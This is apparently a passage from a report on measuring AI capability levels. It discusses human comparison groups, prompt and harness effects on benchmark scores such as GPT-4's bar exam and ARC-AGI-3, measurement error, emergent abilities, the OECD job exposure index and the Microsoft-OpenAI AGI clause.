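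| Scheme | Comparison group |
|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Emerging | an unskilled person |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent to Exceptional | adults who have the skill |
| Morris and colleagues, Superhuman | everyone |
| Burnell and colleagues | a representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | a well-educated adult |
| OECD | average people on some scales, experts on others |

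Skilled adults are a sensible comparison group for an employer who would otherwise hire one. Burnell and colleagues want to capture the full range of human ability, but they leave out people with less schooling because many real tasks need knowledge usually gained through formal education. The OECD says its mixture of comparison groups should either become more consistent or be deliberate.

Hendrycks and colleagues explain that by "well-educated adult" they mean a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the test, not someone with a college degree. Researchers couldn't recruit such people without testing them first, so the phrase works more like a pass mark than a comparison group. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* still gives the definition its highest grade for specifying whom to compare with.

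The same score can earn a different level depending on the comparison group. Suppose scores on a task follow a normal curve, and a system scores 1.3 standard deviations above the general average. It outperforms about 90 percent of everyone, so it is Expert. If the average among people who have the skill is one standard deviation higher, with the same spread, the system outperforms only about 62 percent of them, so it is Competent. To be Expert in this group, it would need a score that only about 1 percent of the general population reach.

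Assessors also have to decide who "has" a skill. If they draw the line at a particular score, the same system can end up at three different levels:

| Comparison group | System's percentile | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 90th | Expert |
| People above the general average | 81st | Competent |
| People at least one standard deviation above it | 39th | Emerging |

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, would use the whole world population instead. They object that AI researchers often compare systems with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. They start from the 18 ADeLe scales and define a question's level as

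L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's people who would answer correctly and B is a base that they estimate for each scale. If B is 10, one person in ten can answer a level-1 question and one in a hundred can answer a level-2 question.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so researchers take people's results on existing tests, such as PISA, and ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would do. The model has to allow for age, schooling, language and what people forget after they leave school. To check the method, they used it to predict a test's overall results from those of smaller groups, and the best versions had low errors. But this check covers only people who took the tests, and the estimates matter most for people who never take them.

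A world scale makes sense for general abilities such as reasoning, but it would be much less useful for specialized knowledge. Most people know no contract law, so a first-year law student would already be near the top.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for American lawyers, with a score of 298 out of 400, in the top 10 percent of test-takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out which test-takers OpenAI meant. The organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report gave no source for the top-10-percent figure.

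The closest match was a February sitting of a similar exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, 426 people there were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups. The last column below shows which of the 2023 levels each result falls under.

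| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays | Level on the whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th | Expert or just short of it |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th | Competent |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd | Competent |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th | Emerging |

The last row is calculated from the one above it. About 31 percent of first-time test-takers score below the usual pass mark of 270, and 62 percent score below GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore outperforms (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 45 percent, of those who pass. (The paper's abstract gives 48 percent, but its results section gives 45.) These are estimates, because Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal curve and worked out their spread from pass rates in New York.

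Under the 2023 rule, the comparison group is adults who have the skill, which seems to mean people who passed the bar exam. Compared with them, GPT-4 would be Emerging. But these people had just spent weeks or months preparing. Lawyers who passed 20 years ago would probably do worse without studying again, so GPT-4 might have ranked higher among practising lawyers.

The essay results, which make up half the score, are also doubtful. Lawyers marked GPT-4's essays, but they didn't report using an official rubric or having an examiner's training. They compared the essays with examples of good answers whose scores were unknown.

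Martínez adds that the exam tests general law rather than any particular state's law, and that multiple-choice questions are unlike a lawyer's work. He also objects that people have to take it without books, while GPT-4 was trained on a huge amount of text. This last objection is less convincing, since people also bring whatever they have memorized. The comparison group is a bigger problem, because changing it can move the same answers up or down by two levels.

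### Prompts

Martínez also tested how much GPT-4's multiple-choice results depended on the prompt. GPT-4 answered 70.9 percent of the questions correctly when simply asked to answer them. It answered 79.5 percent correctly when told to respond as if it were taking the bar exam and given an answer format and sample questions with explanations.

| Prompt | July test-takers | First-time test-takers | Those who passed |
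|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 70th (Competent) | 64th (Competent) | 48th (Emerging) |
| Detailed | 95th (Expert) | 87th (Competent) | 82nd (Competent) |

The same model could therefore be rated anywhere from Emerging to Expert on the same questions. Some settings matter less; changing how random GPT-4's answers were, for example, had no clear effect.

An assessor needs a rule for which prompt to use, but few definitions include one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that even Hendrycks and colleagues' fairly detailed definition doesn't state whether prompted performance is enough.

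### How good the human results are

Researchers often report too little about their comparisons with people for readers to check them, even if the studies were done carefully. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduced benchmarks for answering questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human result, and another 28 gave one without the number of participants. Only one report mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

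To see whether such details matter, Kang and colleagues tested people on 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks. They varied how long people saw the image and whether they read the question first. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50 percent on average.

| Time with the image | Question after the image | Question before the image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 seconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
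| As long as they liked | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people who got only a glimpse and read the question afterwards, but only six beat the people who read the question first and took as long as they liked. The comparison is extreme, since few researchers would use a glimpse to decide whether AI had reached human level. But even with unlimited time, reading the question first raised people's scores by five percentage points.

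People can do better than they did under even the best of these conditions. On V*, a benchmark that involves finding small details in large images, they scored at most 60.6 percent, compared with 98.95 percent in the benchmark's original report. The two studies used different selections of questions and answer formats, but Kang and colleagues also suspect that people couldn't make out some of the details on a screen of fixed size. They recommend letting people zoom in, or stating that the display limited the result.

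Researchers also summarize people's results in different ways. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests biological research skills that could be misused, uses the experts' average. The better of two randomly chosen experts outperforms about two thirds of all experts on average, and the best of five outperforms about five sixths. "Matching the experts" is therefore a higher standard in *TasteVal*, and it would rise further if more experts attempted each task.

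ARC Prize used to compare an AI system's efficiency on each level of the ARC-AGI-3 games with that of the second-best human player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that it now uses the median player, so that one person's lucky run no longer sets the standard.

Better reporting would let readers see when these differences make human results incomparable, although it wouldn't remove the differences. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited and how the human test differed from the AI one. Developers who use a measure such as the best attempt must also justify that choice.

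### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The largest recent difference between test conditions comes from the *harness*, the software around a model that determines what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games with two harnesses. Its standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets the model keep whatever written notes it chooses. The other uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

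ARC Prize published the results for every amount of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two scores people usually quote, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 to about 80 points. Reasoning effort made a big difference with the standard harness and almost none with the other, so someone who tested only one harness would misjudge how much effort matters.

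OpenAI had already found the likely cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record became too long. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

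OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its main argument is reasonable. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them with that feature turned on, so a test without it doesn't show what customers get. The human players also remembered what they had been thinking, so in that respect the harness with the higher score is closer to their conditions. But the human players had no scratch pad, while both harnesses leave the model with a written record.

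ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between companies' models, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. ARC Prize now reports both results. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with the 99.9 percent result and describes the benchmark as saturated.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes that choice. The gap is real, but the headline overstates the harness's role. Preserving a model's reasoning gives it no information about a game, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 percent on the public games with the same two features. Astra played a semi-private set, so the comparison is rough, but a difference of about 60 points between the models is hard to explain without a large improvement in the model itself.

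Which human result to compare with 62.7 percent is also unclear. The benchmark measures efficiency against the median among people who completed each level, which leaves out those who gave up or ran out of time. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. If the semi-private games are about as hard, Astra scored above the average tester even with the standard harness, although someone who assumed that people score 100 percent would think it was far below.

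The scoring rule also affects the level. ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game, so a system can reason for any length of time before each move without lowering its efficiency score. This is a sensible way to measure how much experience a system needs to learn a game, but it doesn't measure how much reasoning the system needs.

### What a system did and what it could do

If a system solves a new problem in a test, it clearly can solve it under those conditions. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt or memory might have led to success. Nobody retrained GPT-4 or GPT-5.6 Sol between their low and high scores. Testers can't try every prompt and harness, so even their best result may understate what a system could do.

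As with DALL-E 2, the best result can overstate performance in ordinary use. A lawyer who typed a question into GPT-4 without any examples would probably have seen performance closer to the lower score. An assessor should look for the best conditions to measure potential, and copy everyday conditions to predict everyday results.

The number of attempts raises the same problem. If a system has a 30 percent chance of completing a task on each attempt, its average over many runs is 30 percent, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is about 97 percent (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). *ABC-Bench* runs each model ten times and reports the average. The average is the right figure for someone who has only one chance, but the chance of at least one success is more relevant for a hacker who can keep trying and see immediately what works.

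Time limits also affect human scores. *ABC-Bench* gave its biologists at most five hours per task, so someone who needed six would count as having failed. Extending the limit could raise the human average and lower a system's rank, even if the system stayed the same.

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. Several models refused many of the *ABC-Bench* tasks, presumably because their developers had trained them to avoid dangerous biology, and some refused every attempt at a task. The benchmark therefore corrects for refusals and marks a result as uncertain if a model refused at least half the time.

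### Testing the model or the whole system

Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole AI system, including its built-in tools. Developers often don't disclose how their products work inside, and the parts may be hard to separate. Even if testers could isolate the model, the results wouldn't show how the product behaves in use. Psychologists, similarly, don't insist on testing each part of the brain alone before they call a person intelligent.

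But they also see the main difficulty with this approach, which is that a model counts as more "intelligent" whenever someone builds better software around it. They compare this to deciding that a person has become more intelligent after picking up a calculator.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search as a workaround that hides a model's weak memory, like giving the model long records of earlier work. A chatbot that can search may answer accurately even though the underlying model can't reliably recall what it learned in training.

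The calculator comparison works less well when a system makes its own tools. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict where the guards would go. Writing those programs is surely part of Astra's ability, but ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It doesn't compare that result directly with people's, because they had no way to run code.

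Which of the two to test depends mainly on what the level is for. A customer choosing a product needs results for the whole product. A researcher comparing a new model with the last one should keep the harness the same, or improvements in the harness will look like improvements in the model. For a safety rule, testers should use the best harness anyone is likely to build, because a regulator who had seen only Astra's 62.7 percent would have badly underestimated what people could do with it.

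If the AI system has tools, the people it is compared with arguably should too. Burnell and colleagues would give both sides the same tools. Morris and colleagues leave the question open, but suggest comparing a self-driving car's safety with that of a driver who has modern safety technology, since that is the realistic alternative.

The tools that human experts work with increasingly include AI. In *TasteVal*, the experts and the AI systems both had Claude Opus 4.8 to write their code, but the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This is a good way to separate judgement about experiments from programming skill. However, the human standard could rise whenever the coding assistant improves, so an AI system that hasn't changed could drop a level.

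## What errors in placement do to conclusions

Even if the human standard stays fixed and the test is good, assessors will sometimes place a system at the wrong level. Whether this matters depends on what people conclude from the placement.

### How often a good test gives the wrong level

On the normal curve, the Expert level runs from 1.28 to 2.33 standard deviations above the average skilled adult. A fairly accurate test might measure a system's score with a random error of 0.3 standard deviations, or about one question out of 15 on the mathematics contest from the first section.

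The chance of placing an Expert system too low is Φ((1.28 − s) / 0.3), where s is the system's true score and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

| True score | True percentile | Placed too low | Placed correctly | Placed too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 90.3 | 47% | 53% | under 1% |
| 1.5 | 93.3 | 23% | 77% | under 1% |
| 1.8 | 96.4 | 4% | 92% | 4% |
| 2.2 | 98.6 | under 1% | 67% | 33% |

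A more accurate test places most systems more reliably. With half the error, the system at 1.5 would be placed too low only 7 percent of the time. But a system exactly on a cut score has an even chance of being placed above or below it, however accurate the test is.

Assessors see only the measured score, so they need to know how likely a system with that score is to have a true score above the cut score. This also depends on what other systems are like. A system that measures just above the cut score often has a true score just below it, because measurement error raised its result. Suppose the systems that a laboratory tests have true scores averaging 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so about three quarters of them are below Expert. If one of them measures 1.4, the best estimate of its true score is 1.26, and its true score is slightly more likely to be below the cut score than above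 it.

### Why bias is worse than noise

Averaging does not remove bias, an error that pushes every result the same way, as leaked benchmarks do. The next table uses the system at 1.5 again, but with a poor prompt that lowers every result by 0.3.

| Tests averaged | Placed too low, random error only | Placed too low, with the poor prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 61% |
| 4 | 7% | 70% |
| 9 | 1% | 79% |
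| 100 | almost never | over 99% |

If a poor prompt leads assessors to the wrong level, more testing with that prompt makes them surer of it. The margin of error they report would also shrink, because it reflects only how much the results vary.

A bias of 0.3 is modest. Measured against July test-takers, GPT-4's multiple-choice results with Martínez's simple and detailed prompts differed by about 1.1 standard deviations, nearly the whole width of the Competent level.

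### When ten abilities must all pass

If a level requires a minimum score in every ability, each test is another chance to wrongly fail a qualified system. If such a system has a 90 percent chance of passing each of ten tests, and the results are independent, it has only about a 35 percent chance of passing all ten.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a bad prompt or faulty harness can lower many scores at once. If the errors are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the system passes about 60 percent of the time. If all ten errors share a single cause, it passes 90 percent of the time.

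Correlated errors make a system more likely to pass all its tests, whether or not it deserves to. Consider a system that falls short in three abilities, each of which its test wrongly passes 10 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the system passes all three tests one time in a thousand, but if they are fully shared, as when a leak affects all three tests, it passes one time in ten.

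An assessor could allow one failure to compensate for the unreliable tests. If errors are independent, the fully qualified system would then pass 74 percent of the time, but a system with one real gap would pass about 43 percent, up from 4 percent under the strict rule. Better tests of each ability would avoid the trade-off that comes with any change to the rule.

### Below a level, or above it

We can safely conclude that a system is below a level if it measures far enough below it. A system that measures 0.5 falls below Expert by 2.6 times the random error, so chance alone would very rarely explain the result. Similarly, GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, so it would fall short of Hendrycks and colleagues' standard for AGI even if graders were several points too harsh in other areas.

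Leaked questions raise scores, so they can cast doubt on a conclusion that a system is above a level, but not on a conclusion that it is below. When a system is judged to be below a level, the main concern is whether the testers got the best out of it, because a poor prompt or a refusal lowers scores.

### Which of two systems is better

A comparison between two systems contains both systems' errors. If each has an independent random error of 0.3, the error in the difference is 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42. Two systems whose true scores are 0.3 apart will come out in the wrong order 24 percent of the time. If they are 0.6 apart, this falls to 8 percent.

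A bias that affects two systems equally cancels out when they are compared. If the same poor prompt lowers both scores by 0.3, the better system still tends to rank higher, even if both end up at the wrong level. Rankings are therefore often more reliable than levels, provided that the systems took the same test under the same conditions. They are unreliable if only one developer trained on leaked questions, or if the test harness suits one company's models better.

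Levels are a poor way to rank systems, and scores are better when they are available. Systems with measured scores of 1.25 and 1.31 get different levels because the Expert cut score lies between them, even though a retest could easily reverse their order. Systems with scores of 1.31 and 2.30 are both rated Expert, which hides a difference more than twice the likely error.

### When a system crossed a level

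An error in a score shifts the estimated date when AI reached a given level. If scores rise by 0.5 standard deviations a year, an error of 0.3 standard deviations shifts the date by about seven months. Faster progress makes the shift smaller. METR's time horizons could all be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3 (see the section on shared scales), which is a large error in level but only 1.2 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would shift the estimated date when systems reached a 40-hour horizon by a little over four months.

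People also tend to announce too early that models have crossed the cut score, because they notice the first result above it. Suppose a developer releases one model each quarter, the true scores rise by 0.5 a year, and each model takes one test with a random error of 0.3. Then there is about a 56 percent chance that some model will score above the cut before any model's true score reaches it. Fitting a trend to all the results avoids most of this problem, because it gives no special weight to the luckiest result.

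### How fast AI is improving

A constant bias doesn't affect estimates of progress, just as it doesn't affect rankings. If a prompt lowers every result by 0.3, a rise from 1.0 to 1.6 becomes a rise from 0.7 to 1.3, and the gain is still 0.6. But if leaked questions add 0.3 only to the newer system's score, the gain appears to be 0.9, and progress seems 50% faster than it is. A change of raters can also distort estimates of progress, and this is the most likely reason for the apparent decline in numeracy between the OECD's 2016 and 2021 panels.

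Random error makes short comparisons very unreliable. If two systems released a year apart differ by 0.6, the 95 percent interval for the gain runs from about −0.2 to 1.4. With 25 systems released monthly over two years, the interval for the yearly gain narrows to between 0.4 and 0.8.

Changes of level are an even worse guide to how fast a system is improving. A system can go from 0.1 to 1.2 and remain Competent, then become Expert by gaining another 0.1. Someone who saw only the levels would report that it had stalled for a long time and then suddenly improved.

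### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers had an argument of this kind about language models in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collected many examples in which models scored near chance up to some size and then improved sharply. These jumps could not be predicted from the trend among small models, which suggested that larger models might also acquire dangerous abilities without warning.

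Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) offered another explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Many of the tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model has the same independent chance of getting each digit right, its chance of getting credit is the chance for one digit raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
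|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

An ability can seem to emerge suddenly because of how it is scored. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by how many symbols were wrong, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which gave either full credit or none. They then produced similar jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

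Wei and colleagues had already mentioned that exact matching might disguise gradual gains. Their defenders can reply that exact matching is often the right rule, since an almost correct sum is useless to an accountant. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) also reports tasks on which performance stayed at chance and then rose, even under gradual scoring rules. So the choice of metric explains many of the jumps, but perhaps not all.

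Larger models still did better on these tasks after the metric changed, but their improvement often no longer looked sudden. A capability level that requires ten abilities at once works like the ten-digit sum, so AI could seem to reach it suddenly after years of steady improvement. Tracking each ability separately would give more warning.

### Averaging level numbers

Level numbers show the order of the levels but not the distance between them. An average treats every step as equal. Suppose System A is at levels 1 and 4 in two abilities, and System B is at level 2 in both. System A has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.

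If the step from level 1 to level 2 is three times as large as each later step, levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 might have the values 0, 3, 4 and 5. System A then averages 2.5 and System B averages 3, so their order reverses even though their placements are unchanged.

Some conclusions don't depend on how far apart the levels are. If one system is at least as high as another on every scale, this remains true under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. An assessor can also count how many abilities reach level 3 without assuming anything about the distance between levels, although the count discards information.

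### The OECD's exposure measure

*The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper of May 2026, applies the OECD's capability levels to jobs. It compares the level each occupation requires with AI's level on the nine scales to produce an AI Capability Gap index. A smaller gap means that AI is closer to meeting the job's requirements.

The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* outlined the method a year earlier. Job experts would judge the levels required for a sample of occupations and tasks, and the OECD would use AI and statistical inference to extend their judgements to the rest. Both the jobs' levels and AI's levels involve judgement, so errors in either can make the measure wrong.

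In one example, the OECD tentatively placed a teacher's task of adapting lessons to students' needs at level 5 for language, level 5 for social interaction and level 4 for problem solving. With AI at levels 3, 2 and 2 respectively, the gaps are 2, 3 and 2, which total 7. If AI were one level higher on all three scales, the total would be 4.

InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) gives the results for several groups among roughly 900 occupations:

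| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

The 5.8 for educational instruction is lower than the 7 for the single teaching task, even though that task was scored on only three scales. The OECD must have either set lower requirements for whole occupations than for their hardest tasks or combined the gaps differently.

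The paper's abstract calls the AI capabilities "current" without giving a date. The only ratings the OECD had published by then were from November 2024, so the paper presumably used those, despite their age.

The OECD tried at least one other set of ratings. InvestmentNews reports that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, exposure would spread well beyond clerical work to computing, business, finance and parts of management and the life sciences. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* says the OECD may extend the method to scenarios in future work. Neither account mentions a test with lower ratings, which would have been useful because the experts had put language models at the threshold between levels 2 and 3.

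The one-level rise, which seems to describe a possible future, can also be used to check the present findings. If reasoning models had already moved AI up a level by May 2026, the broader list of exposed jobs was already correct at publication. A one-level error in placement could therefore undermine the finding that exposure is concentrated in clerical work.

The finding that clerical jobs are *more* exposed than social work is much more robust to rating errors. If the index adds up the gaps on the nine scales, as its range of values suggests, changing one AI rating by one level can change the difference between two groups by at most one point. It would take at least six such changes to close the 5.6-point difference between office work and community service. A single change could reverse the order of food preparation and sales, which are 0.1 points apart.

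Adding the gaps also assumes that the steps between levels are equal, which the OECD's scales don't guarantee. A gap of zero doesn't mean one AI system can do the whole job, because the ratings for different abilities come from different kinds of system. The OECD presents the index as a measure of potential exposure, and job losses also depend on costs, regulation and what society wants.

The choice of method may affect conclusions more than any individual rating does. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), from the UN's International Labour Organization, compares measures of exposure. Older measures of automation rated lower-paid workers in repetitive jobs as most at risk, while newer ones based on AI's capabilities give higher ratings to analytical, administrative and managerial work. The OECD's measure doesn't exactly fit either pattern, because it rates clerical work as highly exposed but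 chief executives and lawyers as well protected. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* warns that researchers can't yet compare such predictions with actual outcomes, so agreement among measures would not show that they are right.

### Rules that a level triggers

A small error matters most when a rule depends on the level, because the rule either applies or it doesn't. If a system's true score is 1.1, below the Expert cut score, a test with the usual error of 0.3 will still place it above the cut score 27 percent of the time, wrongly triggering a rule for Expert systems. If the rule applies when any of four independent tests gives a score above the cut score, the chance of a false trigger rises to 72 percent.

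Requiring two results in a row above the line reduces false triggers to 8 percent. However, a system that truly belongs above the line, at 1.5, triggers the rule only 59 percent of the time, down from 77 percent with one test. For safeguards, the earlier comparison of harms usually favors the rule that triggers too easily. In a contract, a mistake in either direction takes money or rights from one of the parties.

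For example, under a contract that has since changed, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. According to a news report that Willison cites, a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion.

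That definition is easier to check than "outperforms people at most economically valuable work", but it hardly measures generality. A narrow system that sold extremely well could meet it, and a very general one that OpenAI gave away would be hard to judge.

Several terms depended on the verdict of the expert panel that the companies added in October 2025:

- Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure, its cloud service, would remain the only host for OpenAI's programming interface, until AGI.
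- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- The revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI, as OpenAI explained at the time, though with payments spread over a longer period.

A panel of experts can correct a self-interested declaration and some of its members' mistakes. If five experts are each right 80 percent of the time and make their errors independently, their majority is right 94 percent of the time. But if they all rely on the same misleading test, the majority may be no more accurate than one expert.

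Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms on April 27, 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI will keep paying it the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays a share of its revenue to OpenAI. Its license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products will normally appear first on Azure, though OpenAI can now offer them through any cloud provider.

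The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) also reads the new wording as removing the "until AGI" condition. That is clearly right for the payments. The announcement doesn't address the rights to research methods, so it is less certain that those rights no longer depend on AGI.

The new terms replace a capability level with dates and a cap, which both companies can check without testing any AI. The payments no longer depend on classifying an AI correctly, but they also no longer adjust to what OpenAI builds. A date or an amount of money is a safer trigger than a capability level when it can serve the same purpose. Safety rules can rarely use these triggers, because the danger depends on what a system can do.

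### What a placement should report

A placement should come with a range. If a system scores 1.5 with a random error of 0.3, the 95 percent range for its true score runs from about 0.9 to 2.1, or from the 82nd to the 98th percentile. With no other information about the system, there is about a 77 percent chance that it is Expert and a 23 percent chance that it is Competent.

A report of a placement should also state the rule behind it, meaning the six choices described in the first section. Without them, readers can't tell whether two different placements reflect a disagreement about the system or only about the standard.

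The range covers random error but not the choice of rule. For that, assessors need a sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the placement under other reasonable assumptions to see whether the result changes. A report on an imaginary system might look like this:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Placement | Expert, with a range from Competent to Expert |
| Rule used | average of ten abilities, compared with working professionals, using a detailed prompt |
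| Weakest ability instead of the average | Emerging |
| Simple prompt instead of the detailed one | Competent |
| All adults instead of professionals | Exceptional |

Assessors should list the alternative comparison groups, prompts and aggregation rules before testing, because they could otherwise choose the ones that make their preferred answer look reliable. They can't report every combination, since three of each already give 27 placements. It would be enough to publish the highest and lowest placements, identify which choices change the level, and release the underlying scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for GPT-5, so that others can try their own rules.
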